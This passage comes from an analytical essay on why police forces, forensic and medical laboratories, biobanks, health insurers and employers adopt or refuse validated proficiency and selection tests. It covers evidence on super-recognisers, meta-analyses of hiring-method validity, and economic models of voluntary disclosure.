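Her case also suggests that people judge their own skill poorly, and *Subjective assessment for super recognition* supports this. It found that questionnaires and self-ratings did little to separate super-recognisers from ordinary people, among both police officers and civilians, and recommended against using them for screening. A force that asks for volunteers who are "good with faces" will miss some of its best recognisers.

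The Metropolitan Police used a test to choose its specialist team, but outsiders could not check it. Robertson and colleagues report that the force recruited members for their particular interest in face recognition and their results on an undisclosed test of facial memory. Davis writes that the team consisted mainly of the top scorers on pilot tests that an undergraduate he supervised had put on the force's intranet in December 2013. The student's project was meant to find out whether the force's computers could run the tests, not to measure ability accurately, and nearly 1,500 people started them. The selection appears to have worked reasonably well, as four members of the team averaged 95.8% when Robertson and colleagues gave them the Glasgow test. But four people are too few to establish how good the whole team was, and without the pass mark outsiders could not tell how selective the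 force had been.

### Specialist examiners in Europe

The digital imaging working group of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes runs a yearly proficiency test for facial examiners. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that the 2018 test went to 16 individual examiners and 19 laboratories, from 27 departments in 14 countries. The laboratories submitted group answers from teams of two to seven people, so a good result could hide a weak examiner.

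Obertová, Siebke and Schüler (2024), in *Challenges of accreditation in forensic fields concerned with human identification*, surveyed European examiners about their working conditions and received 34 responses from 16 countries. All the respondents worked for government organisations, nine of them in accredited units. All nine reported annual testing through the working group, as did 23 of the 25 (92%) in unaccredited units. Fewer of those 25 reported consistently using a standard method (84%) or having written operating procedures (72%).

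This is very high uptake among people whose units did not need the test for accreditation, but it cannot be treated as the rate for European facial examination units. The researchers sent one questionnaire to members of the working group that runs the test, and another to people on a course for future accreditation assessors. Both groups were more likely than other examiners to know about the test and approve of it. The sample was also small, with 34 people in 16 countries, or about two per country, and some of them may have worked in the same unit. The survey does show that unaccredited units inside this network commonly take the test. It did not cover the much larger workforce that checks passports.

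### Testing at New South Wales Police

New South Wales Police tested on a larger scale and allowed researchers to publish the details. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (Dunn, Towler and colleagues, 2023) describes a force of about 15,000 officers and 4,000 civilian staff. About 8% of them, 1,600 people, completed three tests on their work computers: the Glasgow matching test, a long version of the Cambridge memory test and the UNSW Face Test, which UNSW also offers free online. People who believed they were especially good at recognising faces may have been more likely to take part, but average scores were above the norm only on the Glasgow test and ordinary on the other two.

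The researchers applied two pass marks. The strict one required a score more than 1.7 standard deviations above the published average on each of the three tests, and 15 people met it. The weaker one required only a person's average across the tests to be that high, and 54 people met it, including the first 15. Of the 54, 38 came to the laboratory for ten more tests.

One of these tests imitated the work of reviewing results from face recognition software. It showed a face at the top of the screen and a list of candidates below, any or none of whom might be the same person. The group of 38 was right 65% of the time, and the 11 members who had met the strict standard were right 73% of the time. Both groups matched forensic facial examiners and clearly beat students. On another test, both groups did better than the examiners when the time limit was two seconds per pair of faces, and equally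 well when it was 30 seconds.

When the recruits compared a passport photograph with a selfie, they were still wrong 20% of the time on average, and even the best of them was wrong 8% of the time, according to UNSW (2023). They were also no better than students at remembering where they had first seen a face, which could matter if one of them gave evidence about a sighting. Fewer than 1% of those screened met the strict standard, so a force that adopted it would get a more accurate but very small team.

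### Whether test scores carry over to the job

A police force might accept all these results and still doubt that they reveal much about its own work. Ramon, Bobak and White (2019), in *Super-recognizers*, argued that there was no evidence that high laboratory scores translate directly into better performance on deployment. Standard tests use clean, posed photographs, and no researcher had analysed what super-recognisers do in the organisations that employ them. David White had himself helped to create the Glasgow test and later worked on the New South Wales study.

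The benefit of testing depends on how strongly test scores correlate with job performance. Ramon and colleagues cite a study that compared test scores with performance in a simulation of passport officers' work. The correlation was .46 for the Glasgow test and .41 for a short Cambridge memory test. Another study found a correlation of only .18 between standard tests and the ability to spot a person in a crowd.

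They then simulated a recruitment exercise with 1,000 candidates who averaged 75% correct on the job, taking .5 as the best correlation that could be expected between test scores and job performance. People who score more than two standard deviations above average on a test are, as a group, about 2.4 above it. With a correlation of .5, they should be half as far above average on the job, which in the simulation was a gain of about 12 percentage points. Choosing everyone more than one standard deviation above average gave about 8 points, which cuts errors from 25% to 17%. The gain shrinks in proportion to the correlation, so at .18 even the stricter cutoff would add only about 4 points, which may not justify reorganising a surveillance team.

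The Glasgow test also has a low ceiling. On the police-trainee norms, two standard deviations above average is just over 100%, a score nobody can get. In *When two fields collide*, Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021) therefore consider it unsuitable for identifying super-recognisers, and warn that people who have practised on public tests may score too well. The ceiling would not matter to a passport office that only wanted to find its weakest officers, but the test can miss them too, since some people with severe lifelong difficulty recognising faces get normal scores.

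The UK's Forensic Science Regulator made a related complaint in 2018, which Davis quotes, that police super-recognisers worked without a validated method or a known error rate. Davis separately reports that 73% of the identifications made by the Metropolitan Police's super-recognisers led to criminal charges and 13% were errors. These results come from real cases, but a charge does not prove that the identification was right, and there is no comparable figure for ordinary officers looking at the same images.

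The best evidence so far on whether laboratory scores carry over to real police images comes from Berlin. *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (Ramon and Vowels, 2026) reports on 270 officers, from a force of about 18,000, who completed three laboratory tests and all five parts of a test built from authentic police material. The 68 who met the laboratory criteria for super-recognisers did better than the other 202 on every part of the police test, by about 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations. Laboratory scores therefore carry over, at least for groups. They were much less reliable for individuals, and Ramon and Vowels recommend that forces also use tests built around their own work.

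This answers much of the 2019 objection. It is somewhat more convincing because Ramon was the lead author of both papers, although she had also proposed the laboratory criteria that the Berlin study supports. The 270 were volunteers, and more than a quarter of them may not be typical of any wider group. The police test also measures only what officers can do with real images when they know they are being scored. No study has yet compared the casework of officers chosen by test with that of officers chosen in other ways.

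Doubts about laboratory tests do not make experience or training a better guide. Some of the evidence against experience and training comes from the same tests, and would be weaker if the tests are poor measures. But passport officers also did badly when they checked live people against photographs and when they reviewed software's suggestions, and the three-day course did not improve scores on images that a police service had chosen as typical of its work.

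### How many organisations test

No published survey appears to count the police forces, passport offices or border agencies that use validated face-matching tests, so the rate of uptake is unknown. Dunn and colleagues report that the Metropolitan Police, the Australian Passport Office and the Queensland and Berlin police had used tests to select specialists before New South Wales did. UNSW's *Face off for best ID checkers* (2021) quotes a researcher as saying that knowledge of individual differences in face-matching ability has changed how passport and police officers are recruited, but gives no numbers. The known adopters are a minimum, because other organisations may test staff without disclosing it.

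Official sources give more information about software than about staff. Britain's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner surveyed police forces in 2022, and the answers released in *BSCC-FOI-0823-OC* (2023) concern facial recognition technology. In *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, their 2021 evidence to the UK Parliament, White, Towler and colleagues recommended validated tests for choosing the people who operate such software and for monitoring them afterwards. They added that there was too little public information worldwide about who was using the technology or what training and expertise they had.

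Some evidence about individual police forces comes from their replies to information requests. In 2023 the Metropolitan Police said that it does not advise its officers to take the Greenwich test, and that it had no recorded view on whether the test was suitable for identifying super-recognisers. The Police Service of Northern Ireland searched for records on its use of super-recognisers and found none (PSNI, 2022), which leaves open whether it had ever considered testing anyone. Essex Police's *Super-Recognisers* (2021) says that the force worked with Greenwich in 2015 and 2016 to test staff who volunteered, and identified a number of super-recognisers. The programme "never took off", and it ended in 2016 or 2017. A count of forces that had ever used a validated test would include Essex, although it had no super-recognisers at work by 2020.

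Organisations ask Davis for testing, so he has seen more of these decisions than most people. He writes that most of those he gave a quote did not go ahead. Many lacked the money and staff to find super-recognisers, plan their careers and reorganise work around them. Several UK forces cancelled planned teams during the budget cuts of the 2010s. Some had already used his tests to identify suitable people, so the price of testing can't have been what stopped them. His account gives no totals, and it concerns a paid service rather than a free test.

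## Do medical laboratories and employers use validated tests when the choice is theirs?

Nobody has counted the police forces and passport offices that test how well their staff identify faces. Voluntary testing should be easier to measure among medical laboratories, because many already belong to testing schemes, some because the law requires it. The organisers know who their members are, so when they offer an optional extra scheme, they can see how many join.

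### Errors before the analysis

Most errors in medical laboratory work happen before or after the analysis, for example when someone collects a blood sample badly or a report goes out late. Since 2001 the Spanish Society of Laboratory Medicine has run an EQA scheme for the steps before the analysis. In the scheme's present form, each laboratory records how many samples it rejects and why, then divides the count by the number of common tests it performs on that type of sample. The society sends out no samples and compares the laboratories' rejection rates. A rate in the lowest quarter counts as optimal, and one in the highest quarter falls short of the minimum standard.

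In the summer of 2023 the society invited all 2,409 laboratories in any of its schemes to answer a questionnaire about its scheme for the extra-analytical phases. *Use of external quality assessment in extra-analytical phases in clinical laboratories* (Caballero Garralda, Comas Reixach and colleagues, 2025) reports that 124 laboratories replied. Of these, 63 (51%) took part in the scheme, 57 (46%) did not, and four used a similar scheme run by another organisation.

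Only 5% of the laboratories replied, so we can learn almost nothing about uptake from the 51%. Uptake could be anywhere from under 3%, if none of the laboratories that didn't reply were in the scheme, to over 97%, if all of them were. The true figure is probably towards the low end, because Caballero Garralda and colleagues explain that they ran the survey after noticing that a "very low number" of the society's laboratories took part. If the real rate was 10%, or 241 laboratories, about one in four participants must have replied, but only about one in 36 of the others. That gap is believable, since people in a scheme are more likely to answer questions about it. The researchers nevertheless conclude that half of Spain's clinical laboratories participate in such programmes. The society could have calculated the rate among its own members from its enrolment list, without a survey.

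Only 57 laboratories gave reasons for staying out of the scheme. The most common was difficulty in collecting the data (32%, or about 18 laboratories), followed by not knowing that the scheme existed (23%, or about 13), which is not a refusal. Among the less common answers, one laboratory had no time, one belonged to a company that did not take part, and one had left because it disagreed with the reported results. The researchers speculate that some laboratories also fear for their reputation, even though the scheme is confidential.

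The difficulty with data is plausible, since about a fifth of all respondents still counted their errors by hand, on a spreadsheet or something similar. It may also explain why 86% of respondents said they would be interested in a further scheme, for errors after the analysis, although only 51% had joined the existing one. Taking part means counting errors all year, which is far more work than expressing interest.

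Caballero Garralda and colleagues compare their result with a European survey in which 71% of laboratories belonged to a scheme of this kind, but that figure also depends on who chose to answer. Uptake is easier to measure in an Argentine programme they describe, because the number of laboratories asked is known. The programme invited about 400 laboratories to submit four error rates each quarter, and between 100 and 200 did. Uptake was therefore 25% to 50% among laboratories that already belonged to a larger programme, much like the optional exercises in the GITAD DNA test.

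### A free questionnaire for biobanks

A biobank stores blood, tissue and other human samples for research. *Biobank Quality Management in the BBMRI.be Network* (Linsen, T'Joen and colleagues, 2019) reports two surveys of Belgium's biobank network, run by the network's quality group. All 12 members replied in autumn 2017, and all 13 in autumn 2018. Some questions were about free online self-assessments, in which a biobank compares its own procedures with a published standard or guideline.

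In 2017, 73% of the biobanks had never used one, but a year later 62% were using at least one. These percentages are consistent with three users out of 11 biobanks in the first survey and eight out of 13 in the second, a difference of only five biobanks.

Between the two surveys, the quality group presented the first results to the biobanks. Linsen and colleagues say that the tools were not well known at the start and suggest that the questionnaire and presentation taught managers about them. If so, most of the biobanks that had never used a free tool in 2017 were unaware of it and had not refused it. But there was no comparison group, and the first international standard specifically for biobanks, published in 2018, also gave managers a new reason to check their procedures. The second questionnaire was more detailed too, and managers who had just heard colleagues discuss self-assessment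 may have been more willing to report it.

A self-assessment is also easier to accept than an external test, because no outsider sees or marks the answers. Seven of the 13 biobanks took part in yearly external proficiency testing in 2018, and five of those used programmes designed for biobanks. (The paper's abstract gives participation as 71%, which is five out of seven, not a share of all 13.) Six biobanks explained why they stayed out of the biobank programmes, and better publicity would not remove any of their objections. Four said their customers or sample providers did not ask for participation, two mentioned the high cost, and one saw no added value.

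### Free HIV panels in Africa

From 2002, the World Health Organization's African office offered public laboratories free, voluntary tests of their HIV diagnosis. South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases sent each laboratory panels of ten serum samples, usually twice a year, and asked for results within 30 days. Cham, Maleka and colleagues (2012), in *The World Health Organization African region external quality assessment scheme*, report that the number of participating laboratories grew from 17 to 49 by 2010. They do not say how many were eligible, so the share that took part is unknown.

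All of these laboratories had applied to join, but many did not finish the test. About 11 of the first 17 (65%) returned results for the first panel. The rate fell to 60% for the eighth panel, then rose to 95% for the last one in 2010.

Most of the laboratories that missed the deadline, or did not follow their usual testing procedure, lacked money, reagents or working equipment when the panel arrived. Some were short of staff. Others made do with one kit where they would normally use several, or with expired kits. The organisers sorted the laboratories with missing results into three groups: those that never tested the panel, those that had problems while testing it, and those that tested it but sent the results late or not at all. They then began to investigate the causes and offer technical help. Cham and colleagues do not show whether this was why more results came back.

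Laboratories often ran out of supplies for routine HIV work, so a missing result could also signal trouble with patients' tests. The average score over the nine years was about 99%, but late and missing results received no score, so it mostly describes laboratories that had the supplies to finish on time.

Laboratories that did return results learned of errors they could hardly have found alone. On one panel, 12 of 29 laboratories reported an HIV-positive sample as negative. When the organisers sent the same sample out again, 13 of 36 laboratories got it wrong. The organisers traced most of the errors to one generation of test kits, and most laboratories using one such kit switched to another.

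### How employers can tell whether a test works

The tests that employers can use or decline assess job applicants rather than the employer's own work, so fear of a bad result should matter less to employers than to laboratories. Many of these tests cost money, but a structured interview mainly takes preparation. The interviewer asks every applicant the same questions and scores the answers against criteria set in advance.

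To validate a selection test, researchers compare people's scores with a measure of how well they do the job, such as a supervisor's rating. They either test applicants and later rate those who were hired (a predictive study) or test current employees (a concurrent study). The correlation between scores and job performance is called the test's validity, and would be 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in performance that the test accounts for, so a test with a validity of .50 accounts for 25%.

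The raw correlation is usually too low, for two reasons. First, supervisors' ratings are inconsistent, which hides part of any real relationship. Second, if a firm hires only high scorers, its employees' scores will be similar, so researchers cannot see how low scorers would have done. This is called range restriction. Researchers correct for both problems by adjusting the correlation upwards.

A 1998 article by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter was the standard summary of this research for more than two decades. It gave validities of .51 for tests of general cognitive ability, .51 for structured interviews and .38 for unstructured ones. By those figures, a firm that relied on unstructured interviews was neglecting better methods.

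### Why firms pass over them

*Why some potentially effective staffing practices are seldom used* (Terpstra and Rozell, 1997) examined why organisations did not use five recruitment and selection practices supported by research. According to the summary in *Selection Myths* (Fisher, Risavy and colleagues), organisations did not know the practices, did not believe in them, worried about the law or lacked the resources. A related paper, *Sources of human resource information and the link to organizational profitability* (Terpstra and Rozell, 1997), surveyed the human resources directors of 201 large US organisations and found that they used academic sources much less than sources written for practitioners. That would explain why some had not heard of the practices, but not why others had heard of them and were unconvinced.

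Rynes, Colbert and Brown (2002) measured disbelief more directly in *HR Professionals' beliefs about effective human resource practices*. They asked 5,000 HR professionals whether they agreed with various research findings, and 959 replied. Respondents' beliefs differed particularly widely from the research on hiring. Fewer than 20% recognised that, according to the research of the time, intelligence predicted performance better than either conscientiousness or values. Agreement with the findings was somewhat higher among senior staff, holders of one professional certificate and people who read academic work.

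The psychologist Scott Highhouse doubts that ignorance is the main problem. In *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection* (2008), he points out that the professionals in the 2002 survey knew the weaknesses of unstructured interviews. One of his students surveyed another 206 professionals. Majorities of more than three to one agreed both that tests are an effective way to judge a candidate and that an informal discussion reveals more.

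Highhouse attributes this to two beliefs. The first is that a good enough assessor could predict success almost perfectly, which makes any test with a known error rate look inadequate. The second is that people get better at judging candidates with experience. An early study he cites contradicts the second belief. In that study, school rank and an aptitude test together predicted students' university results with a correlation of .45. When counsellors added their own judgement to the same information, the correlation fell to .35.

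Managers may learn little from experience because they see so few of their mistakes. *Why don't they learn*, a reply to Highhouse, observes that managers often hear nothing more about the candidates they reject, and probably assume that each rejection was correct. Highhouse also suspects that HR staff fear losing standing if they rely on a test. He cites an experiment in which people thought less of doctors who used a computer to diagnose an ankle injury. His account is plausible, but he inferred the two beliefs from research on judgement and hiring, not from employers' own explanations.

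### What Swiss firms used

In *Reasons for being selective when choosing personnel selection procedures*, König, Klehe and colleagues (2010) compared employers' opinions of hiring methods with the methods they used. They e-mailed 10,027 addresses in German-speaking Switzerland and ended up with a sample of 506 HR managers. Many of the addresses belonged to people who had nothing to do with hiring, so the true response rate is unknown. König and colleagues warn that the sample may not be representative.

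Nearly all the organisations held interviews, and 71% of those interviews were at least semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer set at least half of the questions in advance and judged the answers against fixed criteria. But only 18.6% of the organisations used ability tests, barely more than the 15.8% that analysed applicants' handwriting (graphology), a method with little or no validity.

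Each manager then rated up to four methods, some that the firm used and some that it didn't. The table shows how the chance of using a method changed when a manager rated it one point higher on a five-point scale, with the other ratings held constant. It starts from a hypothetical method with a 25% chance of use and applies the odds ratios that König and colleagues report.

| Rated one point higher on | Odds multiplied by | Chance of use rises or falls from 25% to |
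|---|---|---|
| Applicants' reactions | 3.11 | 51% |
| Popularity with other firms | 2.39 | 44% |
| Validity | 1.60 | 35% |
| Value for promoting the firm | 1.35 | 31% |
| Legal safety | 1.24 | 29% |
| Cost in money and time | 0.33 | 10% |

Managers' opinions of validity mattered, but much less than cost or how they thought applicants would feel. König and colleagues consider the concern about applicants exaggerated, since earlier research found only limited evidence that people withdraw because they dislike a selection method. The popularity result suggests that firms copy one another. If they do, a little-used test may stay little used even if it is good.

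These are associations from a single survey in which the same manager reported both the opinions and the firm's practice. The opinions might be a result of the practice rather than its cause, since a manager whose firm had always used personality tests might be more inclined to say that applicants like them.

### Lower estimates for the tests

The standard figures changed in 2022, when Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that researchers had been correcting too much for range restriction and had therefore exaggerated the validity of many hiring methods.

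The mistake came from applying one correction to two kinds of study. If a firm in a predictive study hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores among its employees shrinks to about 60% of the spread among applicants, and researchers should raise the correlation by about two thirds to correct for this range restriction. In a concurrent study, the firm hired its employees by another method, perhaps an interview, so their scores on the new test are usually almost as varied as those of applicants. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the right correction is then generally less than 10%. Researchers could measure range restriction only in predictive studies, but they applied the result to all studies, about 80% of which were concurrent. A raw correlation of .30, for example, would become .50 with the large correction but at most about .33 with the small one.

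Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compare the old and new estimates:

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 |
| Work sample test | .54 | .33 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 |

Even the .31 estimate may be too high for cognitive tests today. The data behind it are at least 50 years old, and a later analysis of 113 studies from this century put the figure at .23. A possible reason, according to that analysis, is that manufacturing jobs have become less common and teamwork more important, so good performance now includes more than doing technical tasks well.

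In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth disputed the revision, arguing that range restriction can also be substantial in concurrent studies. Sackett and colleagues agree that this is possible, but only if a firm hired a small fraction of its applicants by a method that closely resembled the new test. They consider this implausible for the typical study.

### Were the sceptical employers right?

The revision also affects the surveys that found employers ill informed, because the researchers marked the answers against the older evidence. Fisher and colleagues repeated part of the 2002 survey more than 15 years later with 453 HR practitioners in the United States and Canada. On the eight false statements about hiring in both surveys, the newer group did worse on four, better on two and about the same on the other two. In another part of the same project, ability tests were among the hiring methods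 the practitioners used least.

Some of the answers that Fisher and colleagues counted as mistakes now look defensible. For instance, 53% of the practitioners thought that emotional intelligence predicts performance better than general mental ability. In the revised estimates, questionnaires that treat emotional intelligence as part of personality have a validity of .30. Cognitive tests have a validity of .31, or .23 in studies from this century. If .31 is used, the two are about equal; if .23 is used, the practitioners were right.

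The practitioners' other answers are as wrong as before. Of those surveyed, 22% thought a skilled graphologist could help predict performance. On average, they believed that an employer can predict about 60% of the differences in job performance at the time of hiring, which would need a validity of about .77. Sackett and colleagues estimate that six common methods combined reach only .61, which accounts for 37% of the differences. The practitioners' optimism fits Highhouse's claim that people expect near-perfect prediction.

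Employers who left out ability tests had better reasons than researchers recognised. On the old figures, dropping the ability test from that set of six methods lowered the combined validity from .66 to .46, but on the new ones it falls only from .61 to .56. White applicants also score, on average, about 0.8 standard deviations higher than Black applicants on cognitive tests, but only about 0.2 higher in structured interviews. A firm that wants a diverse workforce can therefore leave out the ability test and lose little accuracy, as long as it uses other good methods. Ability tests are still useful to a firm screening many inexperienced applicants quickly, because work samples and job knowledge tests suit people who already know the job.

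The revision halved the estimated validity of unstructured interviews, so it does not support employers who preferred them. The validity of these interviews also varies so much between settings that they would be expected to have none in about one setting in ten. Structured interviews now have the highest average validity of any method, and employers can adopt them without buying a test.

Some of the doubters had evidence of their own. After the 2022 paper appeared, several practitioners told Sackett and colleagues they were relieved, because they had never been able to match the published validities when they checked tests against performance in their own organisations. Some had wondered what they were doing wrong.

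## Why would an organisation turn down a free test?

Some employers don't use ability tests because they expect to gain little from them. An organisation offered a free test of its own work can reason the same way. The test is worth taking if the expected benefit of finding faults and getting credit for a good result outweighs the staff time and the expected harm of having a bad result on record. Making the test free removes only the provider's fee, which is often small.

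### A worked example

Suppose a provider waives its usual $500 fee for a test. (All the numbers here are invented.) The test takes a laboratory 30 hours of staff time at $60 an hour, or $1,800. The manager sees a 10% chance that it will expose a fault, and thinks catching the fault early would save $20,000, so the expected saving is $2,000. The credit from a good result is worth another $500 on average. But the manager also sees a 5% chance of a bad result that outsiders hear about, which would cost $40,000 in lost work and legal trouble, an expected loss of $2,000.

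| | On record, $500 fee | On record, free | Confidential, $500 fee | Confidential, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | +2,000 | +2,000 | +2,000 | +2,000 |
| Credit | +500 | +500 | 0 | 0 |
| Fee | −500 | 0 | −500 | 0 |
| Staff time | −1,800 | −1,800 | −1,800 | −1,800 |
| Bad result on record | −2,000 | −2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −1,800 | −1,300 | −300 | +200 |

If the result goes on record, the laboratory refuses the test whether it costs $500 or nothing, because the fee was only about 12% of the total cost. If the result is confidential, the laboratory's decision depends on the fee. Dropping a fee therefore persuades only organisations that were already close to accepting.

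The chances in the example are the manager's own estimates. A manager with more faith in the staff might put the chance of a fault at 2% and the chance of a damaging result at 1%. The expected saving and the expected harm then both fall to $400. The free test on record has the same expected loss as before, but the free confidential test now has an expected loss of $1,400 instead of an expected gain of $200. Confidentiality can therefore persuade a manager only if they think the test is reasonably likely to find a fault.

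Few managers make this calculation, and it covers only the effects on the laboratory. A false match may send an innocent person to prison without harming the laboratory, if nobody discovers it. Refusing a test can therefore make sense for the organisation and still be bad for the people who depend on its work.

### Stated and inferred reasons

Many published explanations for refusing a test come from people who did not make the decision. In her 2024 report for the North Carolina Department of Justice, for example, the state's ombudsperson could only suggest why other laboratories do not test blind, and she told the state laboratory to consider any other reasons it found.

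Organisations and their staff have mentioned difficulty collecting data, a lack of customer demand for outside testing, not having permission, worries about how the results will be used and fear of finding mistakes.

Researchers have inferred the other reasons, including that employers trust their own experience too much and that laboratories fear for their reputation even when a scheme is confidential. The reasons organisations give may not be the real ones. A manager who is afraid of a bad result can say that the staff are busy, and outsiders will find that hard to disprove.

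### Staff time and customer demand

US health insurers had a choice between an expensive check and a free one. *Competition and Disclosure Incentives* (Jin, 2005) studied health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which normally pay only for care from doctors they have contracts with. Patients find it hard to judge the quality of an HMO's medical care. In 1991 the non-profit National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA) began to accredit HMOs that applied. The application cost $10,000 and the preparation another $20,000 to $90,000, so even if NCQA had waived its fee, an HMO would still have paid between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the total.

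From 1996 NCQA also ran a free scheme. Each year it invited every licensed HMO to report standard measures, such as the number of children immunised and women screened for breast cancer, and it surveyed members about their satisfaction. The table, calculated from Jin's counts, compares the two schemes.

| Year | HMOs operating | Applied for or held accreditation | Published through the free scheme |
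|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 631 | 228 (36%) | 151 (24%) |
| 1997 | 651 | 241 (37%) | 209 (32%) |
| 1998 | 647 | 235 (36%) | 173 (27%) |

More HMOs took part in the expensive scheme than in the free one every year. The comparison is not exact, because full accreditation lasted three years, whereas HMOs had to decide about the free scheme annually. Even so, price was clearly not the reason most HMOs stayed out of the free scheme.

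Some HMOs declined partly because of the work involved. An HMO needed information systems to collect and standardise its doctors' records. This was easier when the doctors belonged to organised groups than when they practised alone, and HMOs that dealt mainly with groups were more likely to take part. So were large, old and chain-owned HMOs, which could spread the cost over more patients or already had the systems. As a result, the participants covered about half of all HMO patients.

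Accreditation also took a lot of work, and HMOs had to pay for it, yet it was more popular than the free scheme, probably because customers demanded it. Jin notes that Xerox and other large employers required or requested accreditation before they would sign a contract, and that a number of states accepted it as meeting part of their licensing rules. Anyone could also look up an HMO's accreditation free of charge, on a website or by phone, whereas the free scheme's data cost a buyer $800 to $3,000, although *U.S. News & World Report* turned them into star ratings that any reader could use.

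The demand for accreditation is also some reason to believe the Belgian biobanks when they said that nobody asked them for outside testing. In the worked example, a customer who did ask could reverse the decision by raising the expected credit from $500 to more than $1,800.

The figures for the free scheme count only HMOs that published their data, so an HMO missing from the public list may still have measured itself. Jin cites interviews with 24 health plans, all of which used the scheme's measures for their own quality control. *U.S. News* published data from 36 fewer HMOs in 1998 than in 1997, so at least that many must have stopped publishing, merged or closed. NCQA began to require audits of the data in 1998, which may have put some off. *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure* (2002), an article in the *Journal of the American Medical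 Association*, raised the more worrying possibility that HMOs would refuse to release unfavourable data.

### Test results in court

Crime laboratories face a risk that health insurers do not, because prosecutors may have to disclose a failed test to the defence. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision, prosecutors in US criminal cases must give the defence material evidence that could help the accused. A South Carolina ruling reproduced by FindLaw applies this duty to proficiency tests. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the outcome of the case. It can include impeachment evidence, which makes a witness less believable. Forensic examiners often testify for the prosecution, so a failed test may be impeachment evidence.

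The South Carolina courts disagreed about what to do when a defendant had not received such results. In the case that Justia publishes as *Duncan Proctor v. State (Dorchester)*, the state's Court of Appeals found that the results "could very well be material" for impeachment and cross-examination. It sent the case back for a judge to reconsider whether to order their disclosure. In 2004 the state's Supreme Court agreed that the original pretrial hearing had been flawed, but saw no error that justified sending the case back. A laboratory manager deciding whether to take an optional test could not easily predict from these rulings how a court would treat a failure.

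A failure could also damage more than one case. If an examiner testifies twenty times in the years after a bad result, twenty defence lawyers may try to use it. The expected harm is therefore large even when the chance of failing is small, and hard tests, such as the 2023 firearms kit, raise that chance. A manager who worried mainly about how results would be used in court would choose an easier kit.

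A failed test does limited damage in court, however. The National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US Justice Department, suggests that prosecutors whose DNA analyst has failed a test explain the laboratory's quality controls and point to other signs that the work was sound, such as the analyst having typed the victim's own DNA correctly. It also suggests telling the jury that a second analyst reviews every real case before the report goes out, which does not happen in blind testing. That argument would not work for the firearms section in Houston, where two examiners have to agree on mock cases as well as real ones.

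Legal exposure cannot be the main reason so few laboratories use blind tests. Nearly all US crime laboratories use declared tests, which a lawyer can also ask about, and they accept that risk because accreditation requires the tests. NIST's digital forensics study gave nobody an individual score, which left very little for a lawyer to ask for, but few people finished it.

Taking tests can also help in court. An examiner with a record of correct answers on blind cases can cite it to the jury when the defence asks how often the laboratory makes mistakes.

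### Reputation and confidence

A bad result can lose an organisation customers even if nobody sues. NCQA published every accreditation decision, including refusals. Just over 60% of applicants received full accreditation, so an HMO that applied took a real risk of getting something less. In the studies Jin reviews, accreditation and overall ratings affected which health plan patients chose, but specific measures such as immunisation rates did not. An HMO therefore had more reason to fear a low star rating than a poor figure on a single measure.

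Publishing a result can also harm a whole industry. In an example Jin takes from earlier economic theory, a company whose cigarettes are less addictive than its rivals' may keep quiet about it, because saying so would remind smokers that all cigarettes are addictive. Forensic examiners may face a similar problem. Some forensic disciplines have traditionally claimed an error rate of zero, so a laboratory that announced a rate of 1% could look worse than competitors that had never measured theirs, and could make juries doubt the whole discipline.

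A manager who is confident in experience can refuse a test without having anything to hide. Evidence from hiring and face identification suggests that such confidence is often misplaced. In the worked example, a confident manager sees no reason to take even a confidential test. This confidence is also hard to correct, because managers who refuse tests see fewer of their laboratory's mistakes.

### The wish not to know

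People sometimes choose not to learn things they could find out for free. Psychologists and economists call this information avoidance. Someone at risk of Huntington's disease, for instance, may decline a genetic test because they would rather live with the uncertainty than with a bad result. A manager might decline a test of their organisation for the same reason, though they are unlikely to say so in a survey.

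An organisation may also refuse a free test because it expects no gain in reputation. Suppose customers rate laboratories from 0 to 100 and give an untested laboratory the average, 50. A laboratory that does not know its own quality considers a free test whose result always becomes public. Its rating after the test could be anywhere from 0 to 100, but the average of the possible ratings is still 50. Because the test also takes staff time, the laboratory should refuse unless it hopes to find faults it can fix.

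Now suppose the laboratory can hide a bad result. Half the time it scores above 50, with an average of 75, and publishes. The other half of the time it says nothing, and customers still rate it 50. Its average rating is 62.5, so taking the test raises it by 12.5 points.

A rule that forces organisations to reveal results can put them off taking tests. In Matthews and Postlewaite's formal model in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), a seller will decline to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, sellers test because they can keep bad results to themselves, and buyers who know this become suspicious of any seller who stays silent.

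Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that makes a thing more valuable from information that only reveals its value early. A proficiency test that leads a laboratory to fix a fault provides the first kind. A test that only moves customers from one laboratory to another is much less useful to society, but each laboratory still has a reason to pay for it. In Shavell's model, voluntary disclosure leads to too much information gathering, and he concludes that it is desirable to require sellers to disclose.

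Strategic ignorance may explain some of crime laboratories' reluctance, because the law can force them to disclose bad results. It is a poor explanation for the low participation in the Spanish scheme for errors made before the analysis, because that scheme is confidential.

### Why silence should not last

The laboratory that hid its bad results gained 12.5 points only because customers kept assuming that undisclosed results were average. Grossman (1981) argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that sensible customers would not assume this.

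His example is a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie, because buyers will count the apples later. If he says there are at least six, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude the box is empty. The seller expects buyers to reason this way, so he states the true number. The argument works even if he has no competitors.

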